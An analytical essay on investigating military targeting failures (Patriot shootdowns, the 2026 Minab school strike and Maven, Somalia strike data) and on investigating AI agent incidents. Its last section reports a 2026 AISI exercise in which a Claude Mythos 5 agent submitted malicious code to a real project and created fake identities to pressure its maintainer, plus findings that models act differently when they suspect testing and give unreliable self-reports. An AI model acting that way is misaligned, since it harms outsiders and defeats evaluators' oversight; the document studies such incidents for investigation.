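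Such explanations can spread responsibility so widely that nobody has to answer for anything, but investigators can also use them to find particular decisions. Somebody allowed the battery to begin operating near a busy air route before its communications equipment had arrived, and somebody decided that it could fire in self-defence while cut off. Those officers may have had good reasons, such as protecting ground troops from missile attack. None of the public findings names them or examines their reasons, although their choices probably mattered more than anything the crew did in that minute.

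### What the Army changed, and what it resisted

The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that all crews check their IFF with a controller after take-off, and that engineers modify the Tornado to give a cockpit warning of every kind of IFF failure. Either measure might have saved the crew of ZG710.

The US Army rewrote much of the Patriot's software, in a version called PDB-6, and tried moving the decision to fire from the two people in a battery's van to a larger team at battalion headquarters. Hawley compares this arrangement to the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser. It would give the decision-makers more information, but a larger team helps only if its members check reports against the data. The Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, had a combat information centre, and its crew still convinced one another that they were seeing a diving fighter.

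When the Army tested these changes in 2006, soldiers completed their training events without reaching the required standard, and simulated friendly-fire shootdowns were still "all-too-frequent." Army evaluators concluded that operators needed more preparation for the new software than the Army's training standard provided. Yet those who requested the software's release to units mostly ignored these problems and gave the usual assurance that all was well with the system.

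Hawley also describes more routine resistance. Testers treated soldiers' performance as a support issue, separate from the weapon's performance. Developers called operators' mistakes isolated training problems that could be fixed later, but they mostly went unfixed. Officials could also buy and count new hardware, while better judgment took years of practice and was harder to demonstrate.

Training improved slowly. Hawley reports that the Army's air-defence school began revising its courses to include more active problem-solving and fewer drills. But when DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, examined the next major software version in tests that ended in January 2013, almost ten years after the shootdowns, it found that training still did not prepare operators for complex engagements.

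### Kuwait, 2026

The coalition again lost aircraft to friendly fire over Kuwait in March 2026, in the first days of the US war with Iran. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) stated that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. The shootdown happened just after seven in the morning in Kuwait, and all six crew members ejected and survived.

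The phrase "air defences" led many people to suspect a Patriot. Three days later, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) cited the 2003 shootdowns and reported that the consensus pointed to a Kuwaiti Patriot. The evidence soon pointed instead to a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot, who had fired three missiles, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Ukrainska Pravda's *Kuwaiti pilot accidentally downs three US F-15s over Kuwait* (2026). An Iranian drone had just killed six American service members at a port, and Kuwaiti officials were on edge.

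Janes called the claim that a single jet was responsible uncorroborated. But Newdick (2026), in *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*, examined videos that seem to show an F/A-18 close to a burning F-15E. The damage suggested a small heat-seeking missile fired from behind, not a Patriot. Newdick could not confirm that the videos were authentic. If they are, we can learn little from the case about automated missile batteries, because a pilot near enough to see the aircraft probably fired each time.

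It may still reveal something about command and identification. A former F/A-18 pilot told Newdick that one accidental launch was conceivable but three were not, and suggested that a ground controller might have directed the pilot towards the wrong aircraft. One broken IFF transponder can explain the loss of one Tornado, but three are very unlikely to fail separately at the same moment. If each had an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. A shared cause is much more likely, such as missing codes, a faulty interrogator on the Kuwaiti side, wrong information from a controller or a pilot who never sent a query. Investigators would also have to consider whether the pilot fired deliberately, though no published evidence shows that he did.

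No official explanation has appeared. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) said in late September that public information had not fully explained the misidentification. *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (Congressional Research Service, 2026), updated on 5 October, lists the three F-15Es as friendly-fire losses but gives no cause. The delay is not yet unusual, since the British and American findings on the Tornado took about 14 months.

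The US lost another jet on 4 December, when an F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after what Central Command's preliminary investigation called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (CBS News, *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). Abraham (2026), in *Iran war*, reports that the Pentagon is replacing the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting". The new term is no more informative about the cause, and it could suggest that whoever aimed made the mistake, even when the wrong identification came from somewhere else.

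The 2024 Gettysburg case is better evidence of whether the lessons of 2003 lasted, because the Navy has published an investigation. Air Force Times describes a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment behind the shootdown. The cruiser's IFF was unreliable, its data link kept failing, and the team on watch did not know how far to trust either. The Army's reforms could not have prevented this, because the Gettysburg belonged to a different service and used a different weapon. But the Defense Science Board had warned the whole Pentagon about IFF and shared data almost 20 years earlier.

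## Tracing bad data through target-selection software

In the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, a computer mislabelled an aircraft shortly before the missiles were fired. In the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, the mislabelling was probably about ten years old. American records still listed the building as part of a naval base. The US military was also using new software to find and rank targets, so investigators had to ask whether the software had contributed to the deaths or had only repeated the old error.

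### The school and the death toll

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on Saturday 28 February 2026. The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, stood on the same block as buildings of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps navy. Teachers told pupils that morning that the school was closing and phoned their parents, many of whom later said they had half an hour or less to get there. A teacher standing in the yard said the first explosion came at around 11:16 and the second less than a minute later. A Red Crescent doctor said staff had moved some pupils to the prayer room after the first missile, and that the second hit that area.

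These accounts come from the incident record of Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths in war. Most of its sources describe two missiles, though a few report three strikes. Boys used the ground floor of the school, and more boys than girls died, although many news reports called it a girls' school.

| Date | Who gave the figure | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | Iran's state broadcaster | 40 |
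| 28 February | The governor of Minab | 51 students |
| 1 March | Iran's education ministry | 149 students |
| March | Iranian state media | 168 |
| 11 March | Iranian officials, in The New York Times | At least 175 |
| 9 April | The Minab prosecutor | 156, including 120 students |
| 8 October | Airwars | At least 157, including 123 children |

The early figures came out while people were still searching the rubble. At first, officials could not identify about 40% of the bodies, which made double counting easy. The prosecutor later lowered the official toll from 168 to 156: 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus.

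Airwars accepts a government's figure only after matching the names to independent sources. It first matched 152 of the prosecutor's 156 names, and by October it had identified 157 people by name. The two counts are close, and Iran had no reason to lower its own figure unless the higher one was wrong. A toll of just under 160 is therefore much more credible than 175.

### A planned strike with decision-support software

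The weapon was a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that flies to a location people choose before launch. *The New York Times* pointed out that only the United States was using Tomahawks in this war. The missile did not pick out the school in flight, so this was not an attack by an autonomous weapon. Military planners use the term "deliberate target" for a site they choose in advance from intelligence and satellite images.

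The software is the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system from the American firm Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that trained algorithms to find objects in drone footage. Google was the programme's first technology partner but left in 2018 after protests over its involvement, and Palantir took its place. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the system combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified the unit best placed to strike a target and proposed a method of attack and which munitions to use.

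Maven includes Claude, Anthropic's large language model, but accounts of Claude's role differ. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. The New York Times (2026) reports that it does not directly create targets but helps identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes it as scanning and summarising documents. Maven can suggest targets without Claude, so some of the disagreement may come from reporters using one name for the whole system.

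Responsibility for Maven was also divided. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the military, handled the computer-vision models. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI office paid for the licences and managed the text functions. A March 2026 memo put the whole system under the AI office, but an investigator would need to question both because they shared responsibility on the day of the strike.

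### How a school stayed on the target list

The building was originally part of the naval base. Satellite images examined by The New York Times show that it was fenced off between 2013 and 2016. They also show that the nearby watchtowers were gone and that the building had three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. Anyone with access to commercial satellite images can check these details, which makes them the best-documented part of the case. The exact date the school opened is less clear.

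The account of what happened inside the US government comes from unnamed officials who had heard the preliminary findings and spoke to The New York Times. They said the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets for the military, had labelled the building a military target, and that officers at US Central Command, which was running the war, used that outdated information to create the coordinates. When the agency's data is old, officers are supposed to check it against newer imagery. In March the investigators did not yet know who had failed to do this, or whether the agency had newer information that never reached Central Command.

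A later report in the Los Angeles Times, which The Decoder summarises, partly answered that question. An intelligence analyst had noticed the changes at the site and flagged them in 2019, in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. The note never reached commanders. Others reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database.

That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. An automated replacement called MARS is years behind schedule, and in 2020 the government's auditors had warned of long-standing problems. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. The system's age is well documented, but the note is not public. Its wording matters because a note saying "this is now a school" would have been much harder to overlook than one saying "possible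 changes to the perimeter".

The Decoder also reports, citing The New York Times, that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, at least three years after the fence went up and about the time the analyst noticed the changes. The age of the imagery would then not fully explain the mistake, because the pictures should already have shown a building cut off from the base. Either nobody looked at them closely, or someone did and didn't change the label. An investigator would want to know the date of each image and who opened it.

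### Where Maven enters the chain

Nobody has published evidence of what Maven did with this particular building. There are at least three possibilities, and they lead to different conclusions about the software:

- Maven displayed a target that was already on Central Command's list, with its old label.
- Maven moved the target up the list, so that it was hit on the first day instead of later or never.
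- Maven suggested the target itself, drawing on the old record.

Albergotti's sources thought the compound had probably been on a Central Command list compiled over decades. That would rule out the third possibility for the compound, but not necessarily for the school building, which needed its own aim point.

Figures on Maven's accuracy do little to settle this, because they measure how well it recognised objects in images. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. No account of Minab claims that the software misidentified a school as a barracks in an image. Even if it had recognised every object correctly, it could still have passed on the wrong label from a database.

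The timing of the strike may also have contributed to the deaths. Saturday is a school day in Iran, and a missile that hit the same building at midnight would have destroyed it without killing children in class. Maven helps people plan strikes as well as choose targets, so an inquiry should establish who set the hour and whether the software proposed it. Whoever set it may have had no reason to think about school hours, since the records showed a naval building.

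### Who approved the target

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said his forces had used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets, and insisted that humans had approved the strike, according to Particle News, an automated news digest. US doctrine also leaves the decision to a commander, but no public document names the people who approved this target or records what they saw.

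There should have been several chances to catch the mistake. In the usual process, according to Albergotti, military lawyers can scrutinise the target list, and reviewers check each target again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If something looks odd, they can ask for computer vision to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this in the Minab case.

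An optional procedure called target vetting tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip it on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is also unclear whether it used this procedure.

### Three accounts of the cause

The New York Times published the first detailed account on 11 March and blamed outdated intelligence. Officials told the paper that investigators had considered whether AI models or other data software were responsible, but that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. They described the error as a common human mistake in wartime.

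An earlier case supports these officials. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken the embassy for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. This kind of mistake clearly does not require AI. However, the officials were speaking less than two weeks after the strike they were discussing, and they still did not know why nobody had checked the data.

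A week later, Albergotti went further in a Semafor article whose headline blamed humans, not AI. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign told him that analysts had missed subtle changes in the satellite images and had either overlooked public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database. Reuters had found that even a list of Iranian businesses included the school. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information than people can.

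Much of this account uses phrases such as "would have been" to describe how the military normally chooses targets rather than what people did in this case. It is good evidence that the mistake was avoidable, but much weaker evidence that Maven played no part, because none of the sources describes what Maven showed the planners.

In September Bloomberg reported a third version, from officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. According to Erfan's summary, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI all contributed. The headline is misleading, since AI was only one of four factors and the Pentagon had not publicly blamed anything. PressTV, an Iranian state outlet with an obvious interest in the story, used a more accurate headline, *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable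 failures’ behind US strike* (2026).

There is good evidence for the staff cuts. The Intercept (2026) reported that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence went from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year, and two current officials confirmed that the number had not recovered. The missing staff could have caught this target only if the centre's work had included checking target lists for Iran and someone had reached this entry in time.

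"Overreliance on AI" is vaguer. It could mean that reviewers trusted Maven's output without checking it, or that commanders gave the software work that analysts used to do by hand. Erfan's summary suggests the second. In that case, much of the responsibility would lie with whoever decided that the software could replace that work, and less with the officers on duty.

All three accounts agree that the information about the building was out of date, but they disagree about whether the software mattered. The September version deserves somewhat more weight than the March denials because its sources had months of evidence to draw on. But those sources were also unnamed, and they may have had reasons to prefer one explanation. Officials who opposed the cuts would want the report to mention them, and officers who approved the target would prefer that some of the blame fall on the software. The March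 sources could equally have been protecting a system the military now depends on.

### Why human approval does not clear the software

A person can approve a target and still have very little influence over whether the military hits the right building. Suppose one version of the software labels a building "naval facility", and another labels it "naval facility, label last confirmed 2012, one later report disagrees". An officer would probably approve the first entry and question the second. An approval signature would look the same in either version, so investigators can't tell from it whether the display helped or misled the officer.

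The number of targets also affects how carefully people can review each one. The public does not know how many people reviewed the 1,000 or so targets of the first day. If ten reviewers had each worked 12 hours a day for two days, they would have had about 14 minutes per target. That is long enough to open a recent satellite image, but a reviewer would do so only if something in the entry gave them a reason to. If the software had produced 100 targets instead, the same people would have had well over two hours for each. Software can therefore weaken human review just by supplying targets faster, even if each suggestion is as good as an analyst's, and automation bias makes this worse.

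Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the founding director of Project Maven, warned of this in Albergotti's article, where he spoke of "short-circuiting critical human review". He also criticized the people involved, telling the Los Angeles Times that a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said that targeting had declined as a career while the military focused on counterterrorism, and as early as 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs. Since he helped bring AI into targeting, he had some reason to blame the staff rather than the software, which makes his warning about the software more persuasive.

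### Why bad data does not clear it either

Palantir and the Pentagon could argue that Maven received a wrong label and processed it correctly. The analyst's note was in a tool that was not connected to the target database, so Maven could not use it. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that Maven malfunctioned.

It is a much weaker defence of the design, because anyone who builds a targeting system should expect some of its data to be old. The Belgrade bombing had shown the danger 27 years earlier, and American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years out of date. A designer can make the software display the age of every label, refuse to rank a target whose label is older than a set limit, or compare the site with public maps, as targeting experts have suggested since the strike. If Maven had none of these safeguards, Palantir may not have thought of them,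 the Pentagon may not have asked for them, or someone may have turned them off. An investigator would need the contract, the settings and the test results to tell which.

Albergotti's point that AI could easily have found the school therefore both supports and weakens the defence. The military hit the school despite having software that could search large amounts of text and compare satellite images. Perhaps nobody had used the software to check for a school. If so, the fault lies mainly in the procedures, but it is still a fault in how the military used its AI.

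Investigators could settle part of this with tests, though none has been made public. They could load the old record into the version of Maven that Central Command was using and see what appeared on the screen, including any date or warning. They could then correct the label and check whether the system removed the target. They could also give trained reviewers a set of targets that included a few disguised errors of this kind, with some reviewers using Maven and others using only the database and current imagery. If both groups missed the errors equally often, the case against the software would be weak.

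### An inquiry that stayed closed

The US military suspected its own forces early. On 5 March, Reuters reported that an internal investigation had found US forces likely responsible. Two days later, President Trump told reporters, "It was done by Iran." On 9 March he said he did not know enough about the strike and would accept the findings. According to PressTV, officials in the inquiry said the United States had known within hours that it was responsible. PressTV is partisan, but the claim is plausible because Central Command knew where it had aimed its missiles.

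The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that the Pentagon opened a further investigation in March and that investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. The Pentagon assigned the investigation to a general from outside Central Command, whom it has not named. But according to Egypt Independent, members of Congress say that the general submitted a first version of the report in April and that Central Command then held on to it. If they are right, the investigation was only partly independent, because the command that had created the coordinates controlled what happened to the report after an outsider wrote it.

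Most of the specialists who might have helped were gone. The Intercept reported that the nine people left at the civilian protection centre were not allowed to investigate Minab, and The Daily Beast described cuts of up to 90% in Pentagon oversight offices.

In June, KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reported that the investigation was in its final stages. The same day, ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) described an attempt to force the report's release by withholding the defence secretary's travel funds. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that on 13 July a group of Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand gave the administration a week to disclose the findings. The administration did not release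 them within that week.

In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told staff to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) adds that the report had been nearly finished for months. No published version had appeared by early December.

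Nine months is not long compared with the Gettysburg and Tornado inquiries, but the Minab delay differs in its reported reason, an election, which has nothing to do with protecting secrets or finishing the analysis. A report held back for political reasons will be harder to trust when it appears.

### What outsiders could establish

Outsiders worked out much of the story without access to American records. Airwars named the dead and grouped them by family, showing which children were siblings and which parents died with them. It relied heavily on Iranian media, some of it state-run, but a false list of 157 named people with schools, jobs and relatives would be hard to maintain. Journalists verified a video of a Tomahawk hitting the base next to the school and used satellite images to show how the school building had changed.

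This was enough to contradict the president and make American responsibility very likely. As of June, the United States had not officially admitted causing civilian harm, according to Airwars, though it had said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base.

Outsiders could not see the target database, the analyst's note, Maven's logs or the record of who approved the strike. These records hold almost all the evidence of what the software contributed, so outsiders can show that the school was easy to recognise but not why nobody recognised it.

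### Maven in Somalia

A comparison of many strikes might show what Maven does to civilians, even if no single strike can. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a November 2026 study for Airwars and The Intercept, looked at the early use of Project Maven's algorithms in Somalia. The journalist Katrina Manson reported that the military introduced them at the Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Airwars had been recording alleged US strikes in the country since 2007, so Shabibi could compare the two years before the algorithms were introduced with the two years after. *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives the results.

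| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The last row follows from the first two. Deaths slightly more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the extra strikes and about 19 from the higher toll per strike.

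Even the change in the share of harmful strikes could be partly chance. About nine of the 64 strikes (one in seven) were harmful, compared with about 31 of the 153 (one in five). If the true risk had stayed the same, random variation would produce a gap of that size in roughly one of every four or five such comparisons.

Any of three other changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each, with or without Maven. The Intercept (2020) reported that President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017. That removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of contractors. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed. The number of strikes that Maven assisted is classified, so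 outsiders cannot compare those strikes with the rest.

Maven could still have contributed by increasing the number of strikes. One of its purposes was to find more targets faster, and the number of strikes more than doubled. The study also supports the narrower conclusion that there is no evidence Maven made strikes in Somalia safer, although Maven's supporters claim that AI reduces civilian harm. In reply to the study's questions, a Palantir spokesperson said that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but Bot Mutiny reports no figures to support this. The published article includes no response from the Pentagon.

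Shabibi also describes a strike in which Maven's role is better documented. In October 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven's algorithms detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. He later said that he and his two friends were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

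If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and a person made the mistake of treating the people inside as enemies. But the helicopters would probably not have fired without the detection, so Maven contributed to the deaths even though it worked properly.

Airwars could test the Somalia data better by splitting its records at two dates instead of one. The rules for strikes were loosened in March 2017, about nine months before Maven, so the two years "before" Maven include strikes under both strict and loose rules. If the harm per strike rose in March and then stayed level after December, the new rules would be the likelier cause. If it rose only after December, the case against Maven would be stronger. The answer would be rough, because the first two periods contain only about 64 strikes between them. The Pentagon could give a far better answer by releasing a list of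 which strikes used the software.

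## Examining a system that runs on a learned model

If investigators loaded the old record of the Minab school back into Maven, they would learn less about Claude, the language model inside it, than about the rest of the software, because Claude can respond differently to the same record each time.

The Patriot's clock error came from a few lines of code, but Claude's behaviour comes mostly from its weights, billions of numbers that a training process adjusted until the model's outputs scored well. The weights contain no human-written rule that investigators could identify as wrong. Investigators could learn from the Zaporizhzhia drone's code which objects its makers had trained it to recognise, but not how often it mistook one for another.

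### Causes and records

Investigators can first check the parts of such a system that are ordinary text and code. A language model agent, which carries out tasks using software tools, receives standing instructions called a system prompt. It runs inside scaffolding, the code that passes it messages and executes its actions. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began raising one political topic in unrelated conversations, and xAI traced this to a change in the system prompt.

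Faults that arise in training are harder to trace. A month earlier, an OpenAI update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI could only suggest that several changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, had combined badly.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) use both examples in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, which sorts the causes of incidents into three kinds:

- System factors stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data, the learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding.
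- Contextual factors belong to the particular occasion, such as an unclear task, a tool with too many permissions or a web page containing hidden instructions.
- Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out a plan. The label doesn't imply that the agent has a mind like a person's.

To tell these apart, investigators need a log of every component's inputs and outputs, including any reasoning the model wrote. They also need the exact model version, its settings and random seeds, a history of changes, and each tool's version, permissions and errors. Some of these records are kept only briefly. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes Claude, kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some approved customers could arrange for it to store nothing.

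The reasoning matters because failures that look the same may need different remedies. A flaw found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, for example, allowed hidden instructions in an email to make the assistant reveal confidential data. From the public record, Ezell and colleagues could not tell whether the model had failed to distinguish those instructions from the user's request, or had distinguished them and complied anyway.

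The scheme has no separate category for the organisation that runs the agent, just as the Pentagon's list of failures omits doctrine. An investigator could therefore list "open internet access" as a contextual factor without asking who left it open. Investigators also have no settled method to use instead, since *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis as "nascent" in AI safety.

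### A test that reached real people

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave several of them a cybersecurity exercise. Each model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking.

One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the exercise. It also created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who approves changes, into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

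AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, counted 19 actions outside the limits of the exercise, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs.

Nine in 43 is about one in five, but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate, along with accounts that later agents found and used. Some of the later agents might have stayed within the exercise if the first had left nothing behind.

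AISI included its own choices among the causes. It had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved, had no system designed to monitor the runs live, and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt implied that the exercise had no permitted solution. The prompt error can't fully explain what happened, because some agents with correct instructions also went outside the limits.

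### Replaying the event

To find out why a learned model acted as it did, investigators can put it back in the same situation and watch what it does:

1. They freeze the system, keeping the exact weights as well as the system prompt, scaffolding, settings and safeguards. A product name is not enough, because a company can change the model behind it.
2. They recover everything the agent had received up to the moment in question, in order.
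3. They run the agent from that moment many times, with simulated tools so that nothing reaches the outside world.
4. They change one input and run it again.
5. They repeat all this with other versions of the model.

Many runs are necessary because a language model calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of text, and the software then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The longer the task, the less likely a replay is to match the original exactly. In a separate incident that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions. Even if it had a 99.9% chance of repeating each action, only about 15% of replays would match the original throughout (0.999 to the power 1,881). Investigators therefore have to look for the same kind of conduct rather than an identical sequence of actions, and should define what counts before they see the results.

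*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's replays. In a long task, the model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that. The investigators took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, resumed the task from there, and used a simulator to produce the outside services' replies. They ran each model 225 times, varying how much information they added about the maintainer.

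However, even the version with nothing added was not an exact replay. The original summary used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and services, and the investigators replaced them with neutral ones. This made sense for testing how the model responds to accurate information, but it did not show how much the misleading summary had contributed. Replays with the original wording could have shown that.

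The replays began with an attack already under way, so they measured how often Mythos 5 continued an attack, not how often it would start one. With the most information added, it continued in all 25 replays. If its true rate of continuing under those conditions were below about 89%, a result of 25 out of 25 would occur less than one time in 20. In July, by contrast, the most serious attempt came from only one of 43 runs.

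For a broader estimate, AISI tested eight models in 100 invented scenarios in which earlier attempts at an exercise had failed. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of 500 runs.

### What 300 clean replays can prove

Suppose investigators replay an event 300 times and the conduct never recurs. If its true rate per replay is *p*, and the replays are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* replays is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. For a rate of 1%, that is 0.99 to the power 300, or about 0.05. A rate above 1% would produce this result less than one time in 20, so the investigators can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of replays gives nearly the same limit.

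| Replays with no repeat | Upper limit on the rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A rate below 1% can still matter. If a behavior occurs once in 1,000 runs, there is about a 74% chance that it won't appear in 300 replays. A company that ran the agent 10,000 times a day could still expect ten such events daily. A clean set of replays therefore doesn't show that the original event was a fluke, let alone that the log was wrong.

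In AISI's scenarios, for example, Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, never attempted to deliver malicious code in 300 runs. Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, attempted it in one of 300 runs (0.3%). By the same method, the upper limit on the true rate for one event in 300 runs is about 1.6%, so these results can't show which of the two models is safer.

The 300 runs were also not fully independent, because they were 100 scenarios run three times each. If the scenario largely determined the outcome, the repeats added little information, and the limit for Opus 5.5 would be closer to 3%. Anthropic similarly warns about sampling repeatedly from the same point in a transcript.

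More seriously, the limit applies only to the replays, which may differ from the real situation. Järviniemi and colleagues found that newer Claude models noted much more often than Mythos 5 that someone might be testing their conduct, and that models that noted this generally did not attack.

Suppose a model detects 95% of replays and always behaves well in those. Only 15 of the 300 replays are then evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't detect a test, and seeing no bad behavior in those 15 is compatible with a rate as high as 18%. If the model detects every replay, even a million clean replays are no evidence of how it behaves outside a test.

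A replay can also overstate how badly a model behaves, since a model that treats its surroundings as fake may act worse than it would towards real people. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of its runs, but in 89% it wrote in its reasoning that the results from its tools were fabricated. AISI therefore left that model out of its main analysis of the July incident. Investigators can check a replay beforehand by testing whether the model can tell it from real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined this for coding assistants.

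A system sometimes passes a test only because the task was too difficult. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered nothing in 500 runs, but the main reason it gave in its written reasoning was practical obstacles, rather than harm or the limits of the exercise. The conduct might appear if someone removed those obstacles.

### Changing the inputs

Anthropic's September assessment covered four other incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during exercises that were supposed to have no internet access. In the one that worried the company most, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The table compares Anthropic's replays of that incident with AISI's replays of the July test.

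| | AISI, July test | Anthropic, software library incident |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Just before the model submitted the code | Just before it committed to uploading the package |
| Change | Up to 16 edits to the summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider | Signs of a real system in the preceding message |
| Effect on the model's statements | After about four edits, it usually stated, when asked, that the attack was harmful and out of bounds | Replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88% |
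| Effect on its conduct | None; it continued in 25 of 25 replays with all 16 edits | Little; it went ahead in about 45% either way |
| Effect of a blunt statement | With an added section headed "do not attack", it continued in 3 of 25 | Told that the target was live on the public internet, it never uploaded by the original route, but looked for a simulated one in 22% |

The two sets of replays agree closely, although they concern different incidents. Evidence that the targets were real changed what Mythos 5 wrote much more than what it did, while a blunt statement usually stopped it. In AISI's replays, the statement failed to stop it 3 times out of 25. That sample is too small to support a stronger claim than "usually", because the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

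Anthropic also found that a reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model in 90% of replays if it was the last thing the model received, but in only 40% if the model had taken three turns since then. The people who set up such an exercise could therefore prevent much of this conduct by stating the exercise's limits, but they shouldn't rely on one instruction at the start of a task that lasts for hours.

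AISI added its facts in random combinations, so the experiment can't show what each one did separately. This matters little for Mythos 5, because its behavior didn't change even with all 16. If a model did stop, investigators would have to add the facts one at a time to find out which made it stop.

### The model's own explanation

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and investigators can read it. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its targets were part of a simulation. In July Anthropic largely accepted these statements and described the incidents as closer to operational failures, meaning mistakes in how people had set up the exercises. In September Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on Claude's statements.

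The company had tested those statements. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the software library incident without its context, and the copies classified 79% of the results as evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly identified about 1% of them as such in its reasoning. It could evidently recognise this evidence, but mostly did not during the task.

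Its answers also depended on who was supposed to read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of replies to ordinary questions, and in 27% when the questioner described the reply as a private note. At least some of these answers can't be reliable reports of what produced its behaviour.

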